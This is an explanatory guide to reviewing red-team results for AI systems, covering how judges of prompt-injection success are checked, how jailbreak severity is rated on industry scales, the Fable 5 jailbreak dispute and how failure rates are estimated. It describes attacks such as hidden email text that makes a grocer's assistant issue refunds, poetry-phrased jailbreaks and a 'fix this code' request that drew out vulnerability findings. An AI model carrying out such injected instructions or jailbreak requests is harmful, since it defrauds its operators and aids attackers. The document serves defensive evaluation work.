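Judging whether an attack succeeded is easier when success means a specific, visible event. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) used a small OpenAI model as the judge of whether a system had carried out a planted instruction, such as showing a false error message. Two people labelled 200 of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with each other on all 200 and with the judge on 196. In the other four, the judge had counted an answer as a success when it carried out the instruction only partly or ambiguously.

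Yin and colleagues put the false-alarm rate at 2% at most, which is 4 out of all 200 answers. Some of the 200 were real successes, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a larger share of the failed attacks. If half of the attacks had failed, that share would be 4%. Either rate would still make a large difference for the invented grocer. If its judge had a false-alarm rate of 2% and still missed 15% of real successes, it would raise 123 flags instead of 313, and 69% of them would be real. At 4%, 53% would be real.

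Studies of AI agents, which use tools as well as writing text, report similar accuracy. The judge in *SynChain* (2026) worked from records of the agent's actions, and a human check of 100 runs found that it had raised four false alarms and missed nothing. *VPI-Bench* (2025) had its judges decide separately whether the agent had attempted the harmful task and whether it had completed it. Their majority vote matched human labels 98% of the time on attempts and 95% on completions. This distinction helps reviewers because an agent that tries and fails to send a payment may succeed once someone changes its permissions.

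Sometimes software can check much of the result without a language model. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), yes-or-no tests check which tools the agent used, what inputs it gave them, and which emails it sent. A language model is used only when the outcome is free text, and it answers a narrow question. The invented grocer could verify its refund failure the same way, by searching the payment records for a refund issued without the required check.

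Exact tests can miss real failures. *AgentArmor* (2025) criticizes AgentDojo, a common set of agent tests, for counting an attack as successful only if every step went exactly as the attacker planned. If an agent forwards a user's private emails but then fails to delete the evidence, the test doesn't count the attack as successful, even though the emails have been leaked.

### Reproducing the failure

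To confirm a flagged failure, reviewers run the same attack again on the same version of the system, with the same instructions, settings and permissions. One rerun is rarely enough. If a failure has a 6% rate, like the refund failure in the invented grocer example, even 10 reruns would all fail to reproduce it about 54% of the time.

A failure that doesn't recur is unconfirmed rather than false, since the original transcript still shows what the system did. If a grocer's AI assistant gives a wrong answer about allergens and then the right one on the next 10 tries, the company should keep the case open and test variations on the question, because a single wrong answer could harm a customer with an allergy.

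Reviewers also need to rule out faults in the test. The simplest control is to run the task without the attack. *LongPIBench* (2026) reports that one model met the attacker's goal in 2% of email-summary runs that contained no attack. If the invented grocer's assistant still pays the refund after testers remove the hidden text from the email, prompt injection is not the cause. The grocer would have found a different fault, possibly a worse one because ordinary customers could trigger it.

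The test case may be wrong. For *On Task, Off Track* (2026), three experts examined outcomes that an automated process had chosen as targets for attackers. In one group, every target was supposed to be harmful, but the experts judged only 86.7% of those they checked to be so. An attack that achieves one of the targets they rejected has worked technically, but it hasn't caused the harm recorded in the test results.

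Software faults can also create or hide failures. Rahman and colleagues discarded 21 of the 300 conversations they sampled because badly formatted output had broken them. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, a check that crashes counts as "false", so a bug in the test could make a successful attack look unsuccessful. Reviewers should look for error messages in the logs before they accept that an attack succeeded or failed.

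### Reading the answers without the judge's verdict

Next, people should relabel the answers without seeing what the judge decided, because a reader who knows that the judge called an answer harmful may look for reasons to agree. The human check in *SynChain* is a good model. The readers received the task, the log of the run, the final answer and any files the agent had produced, but not the judge's verdict or any earlier label. The researchers picked the runs without regard to whether the attack had succeeded. Mixing in some unflagged answers also helps hide the verdict, since readers who know that every answer was flagged already know what the judge decided.

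Readers need the full answer because its opening can be misleading, as Franco's examples show. They also need the written criterion, with separate entries for compliance and possible harm. Two readers are better than one, especially when they are likely to disagree. At two minutes per answer, a single reader would need about ten and a half hours to check the invented grocer's 313 flagged answers.

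If a larger campaign produces too many flags to read, reviewers can read every flag in the most dangerous categories and a random sample of the rest. The developer can also use their labels to calculate its own judge's precision and, if reviewers also label a sample of unflagged answers, the judge's recall. Gao recommends publishing both figures alongside any success rate.

### Grouping flags by cause

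Once reviewers know which flagged failures are real, they group the real ones by cause. Engineers need to know whether the 85 real failures in the invented grocer's campaign come from a handful of faults or from dozens. Similar wording is a poor sign of a shared cause, because nearly identical prompts may get past different safeguards. Two very different emails may also both work for the same reason, such as the refund tool not requiring approval.

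Reviewers can test a theory about what caused a group of failures by removing the suspected ingredient from each attack, or switching on the missing check, and rerunning the group. The attacks that stop working probably share that cause, and any that still work need another explanation. Reviewers need to rerun each attack enough times to tell whether the change stopped it or it failed by chance.

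Grouping similar flags before checking them can save reading time, but reviewers should still read several from each group because one group can contain both harmless refusals and a usable set of instructions. They should judge a group's severity by its worst confirmed member rather than its size, which mostly reflects how often the attacking software reused a trick that worked.

### Looking for failures that the judge missed

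The last check is to read a random sample of the attempts that were not flagged. In the invented grocer's campaign, 15 of the 1,687 unflagged attempts are real failures. A sample of 100 would include none of them about 40% of the time. A sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time, but reviewers would have to read nearly as much as they do for the flagged attempts.

A second judge of a different type can help reviewers choose which answers to read. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers. The remaining 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes the human reader found. Reading the answers on which judges disagree is therefore much more productive than reading at random. A smaller random sample is still worthwhile because it is the only way to find failures that every judge overlooks.

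If the sample turns up a serious failure that the judge missed, reviewers should add it to the list and find out why the judge missed it. They should then correct the criterion or replace the judge, and rescore the whole campaign. The developer already has the transcripts, so it can do this without rerunning any attacks.

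## Rating how much harm a failure could do

After reviewers confirm a failure, they rate its severity, which is how much harm it would do in the released product. The useful measure is how much harm the failure adds to what could happen anyway. If an attacker can already get the same result from a free tool, fixing the failure will protect very few people.

Capability gain is what a failure lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. Reviewers can measure it by attempting the same task with those tools and comparing the results. For example, if a jailbroken model writes a program that guesses passwords, but a free program already guesses them just as well, the capability gain is zero.

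A model can give an attacker speed and volume as well as skill. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) includes larger and faster attacks, or "throughput uplift", among the risks. For example, a model that writes ordinary scam emails may let a fraudster send a thousand personalised ones in an afternoon, even if it teaches him nothing.

An accident has no attacker, so reviewers compare the outcome with what would have happened if the person had not used the system. A wrong answer about allergens leaves a shopper worse off if they would otherwise have read the label, even though the answer gives nobody any new ability.

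A model may also contribute very little to a devastating attack or a great deal to a minor one. Anthropic counts the model's contribution and the size of the harm separately when it rates users who have misused Claude. Its ARiES score combines the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact.

### Anthropic's scale for cyber jailbreaks

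In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS, for jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. Reviewers score each jailbreak on four axes and add the scores.

Capability gain measures how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and information, such as vulnerability scanners, published attack software and comparable AI models. The top score, 4, is for a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output lowers the score because the attacker still needs the expert the model was meant to replace. For example, if a model lists 100 supposed flaws in a program and only 5 are real, the attacker needs an expert to find those 5.

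Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that a technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0. A broad technique is more dangerous because an attacker can reuse it, and because a real attack often takes several steps, each of which may need the model's help. The broadest are universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain.

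Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. Anthropic uses "skill" here to mean skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in cybersecurity. A jailbreak that produces expert attack code only after hours of clever prompting could score high on capability gain and low on ease.

Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A published technique gets the full score. A technique scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Read literally, that rule would give a low score to almost anything a developer's own red team finds before release, because nobody else knows about it yet. Reviewers would do better to consider how easily an outsider could find the technique after release.

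The sum of the four scores gives one of five levels:

- CJS-0: none, or informational
- CJS-1: low
- CJS-2: medium
- CJS-3: high
- CJS-4: critical

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) gives the example of a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, which is rated CJS-4, the highest level. A harmless example of SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a website's database, is rated CJS-0, the lowest, if it comes from common tutorials.

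Two rules override the addition. If capability gain is 0, reviewers stop scoring and the level is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the jailbreak is. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum, and reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- One output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.
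- The developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak.
- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with other unfixed failures.

Because a level cannot be lowered, a team cannot argue down a high total, but it can still dispute the individual scores. The capability gain score is the most tempting to dispute, since a 0 there ends the severity review.

### Log4Shell then and now

Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses it to show how a rating depends on the date.

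If someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and the model had found Log4Shell when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a way into many systems that nobody knew to defend. Capability gain would be well above zero, so reviewers would go on to score the other axes and arrive at a serious rating.

If a jailbreak gets a present-day model to find the same flaw, the level is CJS-0, even though the model has done the same thing in both cases. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0 and the scoring stops.

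The severity rating of 0 applies to the jailbreak, not to Log4Shell itself. A company that never patched its software is still in danger, but an attacker can find the vulnerability with an ordinary scanner, so blocking the jailbreak would hardly protect it. A severity rating is therefore meaningful only with a date and a list of the tools reviewers used for comparison.

### The Frontier Model Forum's scale

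In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which closely resembles Anthropic's draft. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then, according to Tom's Hardware. Reviewers score a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four measures. Capability gain and capability scope make up its severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood.

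| | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Attacks similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs steering by highly knowledgeable people | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
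| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The severity and likelihood scores add up to a final rating from low to critical. As on Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak with no capability gain gets no points for being broad or easy. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a model that helps someone knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Attackers can already buy this service on black markets, so the jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain unless the model works better than the service.

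A score of 0 means that the developer should handle the jailbreak through its usual policies and ordinary security ratings. The Forum stresses that such a jailbreak can still be harmful.

Reviewers who want to know only how much harm a failure could do should use the severity scores and leave the likelihood scores for the next stage. Anthropic makes nearly the same distinction, between what a jailbreak gives an attacker and how quickly it could become a real problem, but adds all the scores together. A score of 3 for capability gain is the maximum on the Forum's scale but one below the maximum on Anthropic's.

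### What the scales borrow from software security

Both scales follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Reviewers score several properties of a flaw against written descriptions, then combine the scores into one rating. A software company, its customers and a government can then discuss the flaw in the same terms, even if they disagree about what to do.

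CVSS accounts for time and place more carefully than the jailbreak scales do. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, the specification from FIRST, which maintains CVSS, puts the properties of a flaw that stay the same everywhere in a Base group. A Threat group covers what changes over time, and an Environmental group covers what is specific to one user's systems. Until someone fills in the Threat and Environmental groups, the score reflects the worst case for both. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends filling them in, because the Base score alone describes a worst case that isn't specific to any system.

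In the jailbreak scales, by contrast, the most important score changes over time, and no axis covers the system the model runs in. A jailbreak would therefore score the same in a customer-service chatbot as in an agent that controls a company's live servers. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that these are completely different risks even when the technique is identical. A developer reviewing its own product can add this information because it knows what the model can reach.

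Resilient Cyber also warns against using any severity score to decide what to fix first. A CVSS severity score doesn't account for whether attackers are using a flaw, whether they can reach the affected system, or how much the organisation depends on that system. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. Reviewers may also give the same flaw different CVSS scores.

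The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced its CVSS-based repair rules with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which produces a decision instead of a score. Reviewers use a decision tree to answer questions about the flaw and the organisation, and their answers lead to an action, such as repairing the flaw at once or waiting for a routine update. Two equally severe flaws can therefore lead to different actions, and reviewers don't have to decide what score is high enough to act on.

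Resilient Cyber acknowledges that SSVC depends on information that is often incomplete. This is a particular problem before release, when no attacker has had a chance to exploit the product. Reviewers can still tie each answer to an action, as SSVC does, and they can already answer questions about what the system has permission to do and whom it serves.

### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was. The dispute began after release, so it was not a failure of a release gate. But both sides had to judge severity, as reviewers do before release, and they had no shared standard for it.

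On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, which went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

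Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to assess Amazon's report. According to her account in The Record, the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code containing publicly known flaws and others they had planted, and asked it to "fix this code". People then assembled the model's output by hand.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Many of its foreign-born employees also needed the models for their work, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that the government had never before used its export powers to restrict an AI model, and that the order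 came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to Fable 5.

In its defence, Anthropic essentially argued that the capability gain was zero. It ran the same tasks on other models and said Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It described what Fable 5 had done as routine defensive work, which the safeguards blocked only as a precaution. Moussouris also thought the government had overreacted, and told Axios that its response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

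The administration took the report more seriously. According to CNAS, it described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic said it had seen only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. The reports that reached officials also concerned several companies besides Amazon and suggested that researchers had extracted information useful for cyberattacks.

Officials also had reason to worry about more than the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from those abilities, and a three-word request had just got past some of those safeguards.

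Much of the disagreement was about whether to rate the answers the researchers got or the technique that produced them. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the answers added little, since anyone could have obtained them elsewhere. The tests are weaker evidence about the technique, because known and planted flaws may be much easier to find than new ones, and the same request might have produced something worse from harder code. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Anthropic is also the source for the claim that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

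Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. CyberScoop describes an agreement with the Commerce Department to deploy the models with new safeguards. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks after Anthropic had withdrawn it. When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5 now passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. This makes sense if finding those vulnerabilities was not the danger. The new filter allowed Fable 5 to return, but it did not settle how severe the original jailbreak had been.

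CNAS blames the outcome partly on the lack of an established process for judging jailbreaks. It proposes that US agencies reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate it on four axes:

- universality, or how many kinds of request it works on
- depth, or whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task by an AI agent
- unlocks, or how dangerous the resulting content is
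- diffusion, or how many people could obtain or reproduce it

None of Anthropic's axes corresponds directly to depth. Depth matters for agents because a jailbreak that fails after one reply is much less useful to someone who needs the model to work for hours.

A shared scale would have narrowed the argument, though the two sides might still have disagreed. On the CJS scale, Anthropic's test results would make the jailbreak CJS-0. If officials had found some capability gain, the same three-word request would have scored highly for ease of weaponisation, and the level could have risen quickly. Both sides would have known that the rating depended on whether other models could do the same, and a neutral laboratory could have tested that while Fable 5 was offline.

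### Whether the baseline should move

A rating based on capability gain can fall without any change to the product when other companies release better tools. Developers could take advantage of this by arguing that a dangerous failure in their own model adds nothing because another company's model already gives the same help. Each model released on that argument would make the same failure easier to excuse in later models.

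Weak safeguards at other companies make the problem worse, because an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. The research nonprofit FAR.AI reports in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) that it attacked four leading models with combinations of published jailbreak techniques. It counted a jailbreak as universal if the jailbreak worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, some for less than $300, but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

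Taken literally, a rule that rates failures by capability gain would let the developer of a well-protected model excuse any jailbreak that unlocked only what an attacker could already get from Grok 4.5. The developer would be right that fixing that one jailbreak would barely slow a determined attacker. But if every developer reasoned this way, they would all hold their models only to the standard of the least protected one.

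Reviewers can guard against this by asking how long the alternative will stay available. Five of the eight models that Anthropic named in the Fable 5 dispute were its own, so it could have restricted them too. Kimi K2.7 is stronger evidence of zero gain because it is open source, as Techzine points out, and no company can recall copies that people have already downloaded. A jailbreak of a competitor's online model is weaker evidence, since the competitor could soon fix it.

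A moving baseline is still right for deciding what a single fix would achieve, but it is a poor way to decide which abilities no company should offer. A developer needs a fixed list of those abilities, and should write it before learning what its competitors will release.

### Developers who rate their own products

The companies behind both scales also sell the models that the scales rate. Resilient Cyber argues that this will make the scales less credible, as it would if software companies controlled the system for scoring flaws in their own software. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic ran the comparison and selected the outside expert who assessed Amazon's report. Its results could still be right, but outsiders can't check them without the exact attack and the test conditions.

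Techzine agrees that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor at most, though it says it knows few of the details. It still objects to Anthropic laying the groundwork for rules that the whole industry may have to follow, and notes that OpenAI was not a partner on Anthropic's draft. OpenAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so the Forum's version has wider support among developers, but it also comes from the industry.

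Resilient Cyber would rather have the scale written by a body such as OWASP, a software-security organisation that is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The writer is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The project also includes people from US government agencies, banks and universities, which makes it more independent than a group of developers writing a scale alone.

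A shared scale also helps little if developers never hear about the failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that outside researchers still have no safe and reliable way to report the jailbreaks they find to AI companies.

### What a total can hide

Two very different jailbreaks can have the same total. These invented examples use the Forum's four scores:

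| | Capability gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak X | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Jailbreak Y | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Jailbreak X is extremely powerful, but only a skilled and well-funded group could find and use it. Jailbreak Y gives a small advantage to almost anyone. Simply adding up the scores gives both the same total, although a developer worried about hostile governments would care far more about X. The severity scores alone (6 for X and 2 for Y) show the difference.

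Adding scores from different axes can be reasonable if each extra point multiplies the danger. If every point on every axis makes a jailbreak three times as dangerous, a jailbreak that scores a and b on two axes is 3ᵃ × 3ᵇ = 3ᵃ⁺ᵇ times as dangerous as one that scores 0 on both, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the dangers. But this works only if a point for discoverability raises the danger as much as a point for capability gain, and a developer would need evidence from real attacks to show that.

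Other designers have chosen different ingredients. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score depends on the share of companies affected (V), the share of models affected (M), the share of subjects the technique works on (R), and the average quality of the output (F):

Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

On 0DIN's scale, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 companies, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with an average quality of 80%, scores 6.95 out of 10. A technique that works on more companies' models scores higher. On Anthropic's scale, the same technique may score lower for capability gain, because an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. 0DIN's scale is better for judging how widespread a weakness is, and Anthropic's is better for judging how much one company could achieve by fixing it.

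The security company Irregular warns about a similar problem in *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes a method for scoring the difficulty of cybersecurity tasks. Tasks with similar overall scores can require very different skills, so Irregular generally recommends looking at the separate scores. Reviewers of jailbreaks should also look at the separate scores and let one decisive score raise the rating. Anthropic's rule about a single dangerous output allows this if somebody notices the output.

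### Harms that the cyber scales leave out

Both scales cover only cyber misuse. Even within security, Anthropic places ordinary fraud and scams outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber filters. Capability gain is also a poor guide to many other harms, because the victim is often the user and nobody is trying to gain a capability. For these harms, reviewers need to consider who could be hurt, how badly, how many people could be affected, and whether anyone could undo the harm.

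Suppose a shop's AI assistant gives one customer's home address to another. The address may already be in a public directory, so the capability gain could be close to zero. But if the customer whose address was leaked is hiding from a violent former partner, the leak could put her life at risk, and the shop can't undo it. Reviewers need to consider the people a leak would hurt most, as well as the average customer.

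Self-harm raises a similar problem, because a chatbot can encourage someone in a crisis to hurt themselves, which a library book does not do even though it may contain the same dangerous information. The harm depends heavily on who is asking and on how the system responds over the whole conversation. A reviewer who looked only for new information could give the lowest rating to a failure that contributes to a death.

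The danger of wrong medical advice depends on the mistake and on whether the patient would notice it. An absurd dose may alarm the patient, while a plausible one that is twice the safe limit may not. The number of people affected also matters, because a system that gets a common question wrong may repeat the mistake to thousands of patients.

These considerations can't simply be added up, because a thousand leaked addresses and one serious injury have no common unit. Reviewers can start from the worst plausible outcome, then raise the rating if the failure could affect many people. Almost any failure could conceivably lead to a death, so reviewers can reasonably treat an outcome as implausible if it requires another unlikely event after the failure.

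### Rating the invented grocer's failures

The cyber scales are little help in rating the three failures from the hypothetical grocer's testing. The grocer can instead rate the harm from each as low, moderate or severe, ignoring for now how often it happens.

| Invented failure | Who could be hurt, and how badly | How many | Can anyone undo it? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: insulting rhyme | The grocer, through mild embarrassment | Anyone who sees a shared copy | Mostly | Low |
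| B: refund without the check | The grocer, by up to $50 each time | As many refunds as an attacker can trigger | Partly, if the grocer recovers the money | Moderate |
| C: wrong allergen answer | A customer with an allergy, possibly fatally | Any allergic customer who gets the wrong answer | No | Severe |

Failure A gives users almost nothing new, since anyone who wants an insulting rhyme about the invented grocer can write one. A customer might share a screenshot, and the grocer might have to apologise. The rating would be higher if the assistant had insulted a customer's religion or made a false accusation against a named employee, because a real person would then be the victim.

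Failure B gives a fraudster money he could not otherwise get. The invented assistant's $50 limit keeps each loss small, but 1,000 such refunds would cost up to $50,000, so reviewers should rate the harm from repeated use, not from a single refund. If the limit were $5,000, the same hidden text would cause a hundred times the loss, so the grocer should rate the failure again if anyone raises the limit.

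Failure C is the only severe one in this invented case. The rating assumes that the assistant told a customer with a peanut allergy that a product contained no peanuts when it did. She might trust the answer and not check the label, and if her allergy is severe, she could die. The opposite mistake, saying that a safe product contains peanuts, could deserve a lower rating because the customer would only miss out on a product she could have eaten. Reviewers therefore need to know which way the answer was wrong.

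## Estimating how likely a failure is in real use

Once reviewers know how much harm a failure could do, they estimate how often it would happen in the released product. The method depends on whether people would run into the failure by chance or cause it on purpose.

When a failure happens by chance, reviewers need to know how often ordinary users do whatever triggers it. They learn very little from ordinary use about a failure that attackers seek, because attackers choose their inputs. The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* describes researchers in Italy who got past the safety controls of 31 AI systems by writing their requests as poetry. Ordinary users rarely ask for bomb-making instructions in metaphor, so a test on ordinary conversations would probably have missed this weakness, even though anyone who reads about the method can try it the same day.

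Attack tests have the opposite gap. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a benchmark the company retired in 2025, used 1,000 human-written prompts, almost all designed to provoke a harmful answer. A model's failure rate on these prompts doesn't show how often an innocent user would get a harmful answer. Similarly, the invented grocer's attack success rate of 15.65% doesn't mean that about one customer in six will have a problem.

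Some failures need both estimates. For example, a shop's AI assistant might reveal a customer's address by mistake, or a stalker might talk it into doing so.

### Rate times volume

For a chance failure, the expected number of events is the failure rate multiplied by the number of times people use the system:

expected events = rate × volume

Suppose the invented grocer's customers ask 20,000 allergen questions a day. The assistant will give about seven wrong answers a year if it gets one in a million wrong, and 20 a day if it gets one in 1,000 wrong.

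Reviewers rarely know the rate, especially when a failure hasn't recurred. They can still work out how high it might be. If the true rate is p, the chance that n conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, so:

e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05, which gives pn ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, a result they call the rule of three.

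The invented grocer replays 3,000 ordinary conversations, each with an allergen question, and the wrong answer does not recur. The rate could still be as high as 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000, which would mean 20 wrong answers a day at 20,000 questions a day. The true number may be far lower, but 20 a day would be alarming for a mistake that could kill someone.

This calculation excludes the wrong answer the tester originally found, because the tester chose the question instead of drawing it at random from ordinary conversations. That answer does prove that the failure rate is above zero.

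The limit also holds only if the people or software checking the replays notice every wrong answer. If they miss 15%, the limit rises from 20 a day to about 24. The test is also weaker if the 3,000 conversations came from a few hundred customers who kept asking about the same products, because those conversations would contain much less information than 3,000 unrelated ones.

The invented grocer would need about 60,000 clean conversations to bring the limit down to one wrong answer a day. It would need far fewer if it tested the condition that seemed to cause the failure. Suppose that 1 in 100 allergen questions mixes two languages. The 3,000 replays would then include only about 30 such questions, and even if all 30 answers were clean, the error rate on such questions could still be almost 10%. If testers tried 600 mixed-language questions and saw no mistakes, the limit would be 0.5%. Customers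 would ask about 200 such questions a day, so at most about one of those answers a day would be wrong.

This gives the same limit as running 60,000 ordinary conversations but takes a hundredth of the testing. It works only if mixing languages causes the failure, and it doesn't cover mistakes in other allergen answers.

### When an attacker keeps trying

The refund failure at the invented grocer occurred in 3 of 50 repeats, or 6%. By the formula for repeated attempts, a fraudster who sends 12 emails has a better than even chance of getting at least one refund, and one who sends 40 has a chance of about 92%.

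Three successes in 50 tries are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3% to 16.5%, so the chance of at least one success in 40 tries could range from about 40% to over 99%.

| Success rate per email | 10 emails | 40 emails | 100 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 12% | 41% | 73% |
| 6% | 46% | 92% | 99.8% |
| 16.5% | 84% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

The fraudster will probably have succeeded by the hundredth email, even at the lowest rate. Reviewers therefore learn more by asking how many times an attacker could try than by measuring the rate more exactly.

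An attacker's likely profit helps answer that question. Each refund in the invented example is worth up to $50, so at a 6% success rate an email earns the fraudster up to $3 on average. Even at 1.3%, the low end of the interval, it earns up to 65 cents. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so the fraudster has a strong incentive to continue. A thousand emails would produce about 60 refunds, worth up to $3,000, although the interval runs from 13 refunds to 165. A low success rate would protect the grocer better if each attempt were expensive or likely to get the fraudster caught.

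Attackers also share what works, which falls under discoverability in the severity scales. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X, and that the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking. People can usually copy a jailbreak without the rare skill that finding one may take. Others keep their jailbreaks private so that AI companies can't block them, according to The Indian Express. Reviewers therefore can't assume that an unpublished attack is unknown.

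### When the tries are not independent

The figures above assume that every email has the same chance of working and that one result doesn't affect the next. Suppose instead that the invented refund attack always works on 6% of customer accounts and never on the others. A fraudster with one account would get the same result from all 40 emails, so sending more than one wouldn't help him. With 40 accounts chosen at random, he would again have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers can check for this pattern by repeating the attack from several accounts and seeing whether the successes cluster on particular accounts.

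Persistence can also raise the chance of success, because an attacker may learn from each refusal or the system may become more likely to comply as the conversation continues. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan's tracker showed safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakening under sustained pressure.

A test of single messages is a poor guide to longer conversations. Cisco (2026) found that attack success rates in the two settings differed by about 55 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and by about 35 points in the opposite direction for Nova Lite. A reviewer who has only a single-message rate can't rely on the formula's result for an attacker who argues with the system for an hour.

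The defender may learn too. If the company notices the first few attempts and closes the account, the fraudster never reaches the fortieth email.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

The rule of three uses only the absence of failures in a test. A test without failures may contain more information, because some queries may have come much closer to a failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information to predict failures that a test was too small to produce. They point out that a typical test has hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

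Their method relies on a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A model might refuse a harmful request 999 times and comply once, so the request has an elicitation probability of about 0.1% even if the model refused it in the test. The forecast has five steps:

1. Collect test queries similar to those that people will send after release.
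2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p. Testers can ask the same query many times, or use the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which makes very small probabilities easier to compare.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
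5. For a release that will receive n queries, set S(ψ) to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability. This is the forecast for the most dangerous of the n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern.

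Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast for the most dangerous query is therefore about 1 in 460 (10⁻²·⁶⁷) among 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 among 100,000, compared with the 1 in 10,000 a developer would have seen after testing only 1,000.

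The danger doesn't have to come from a single query. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each one once, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the formula for repeated attempts, except that the chance of success can vary between attempts. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed.

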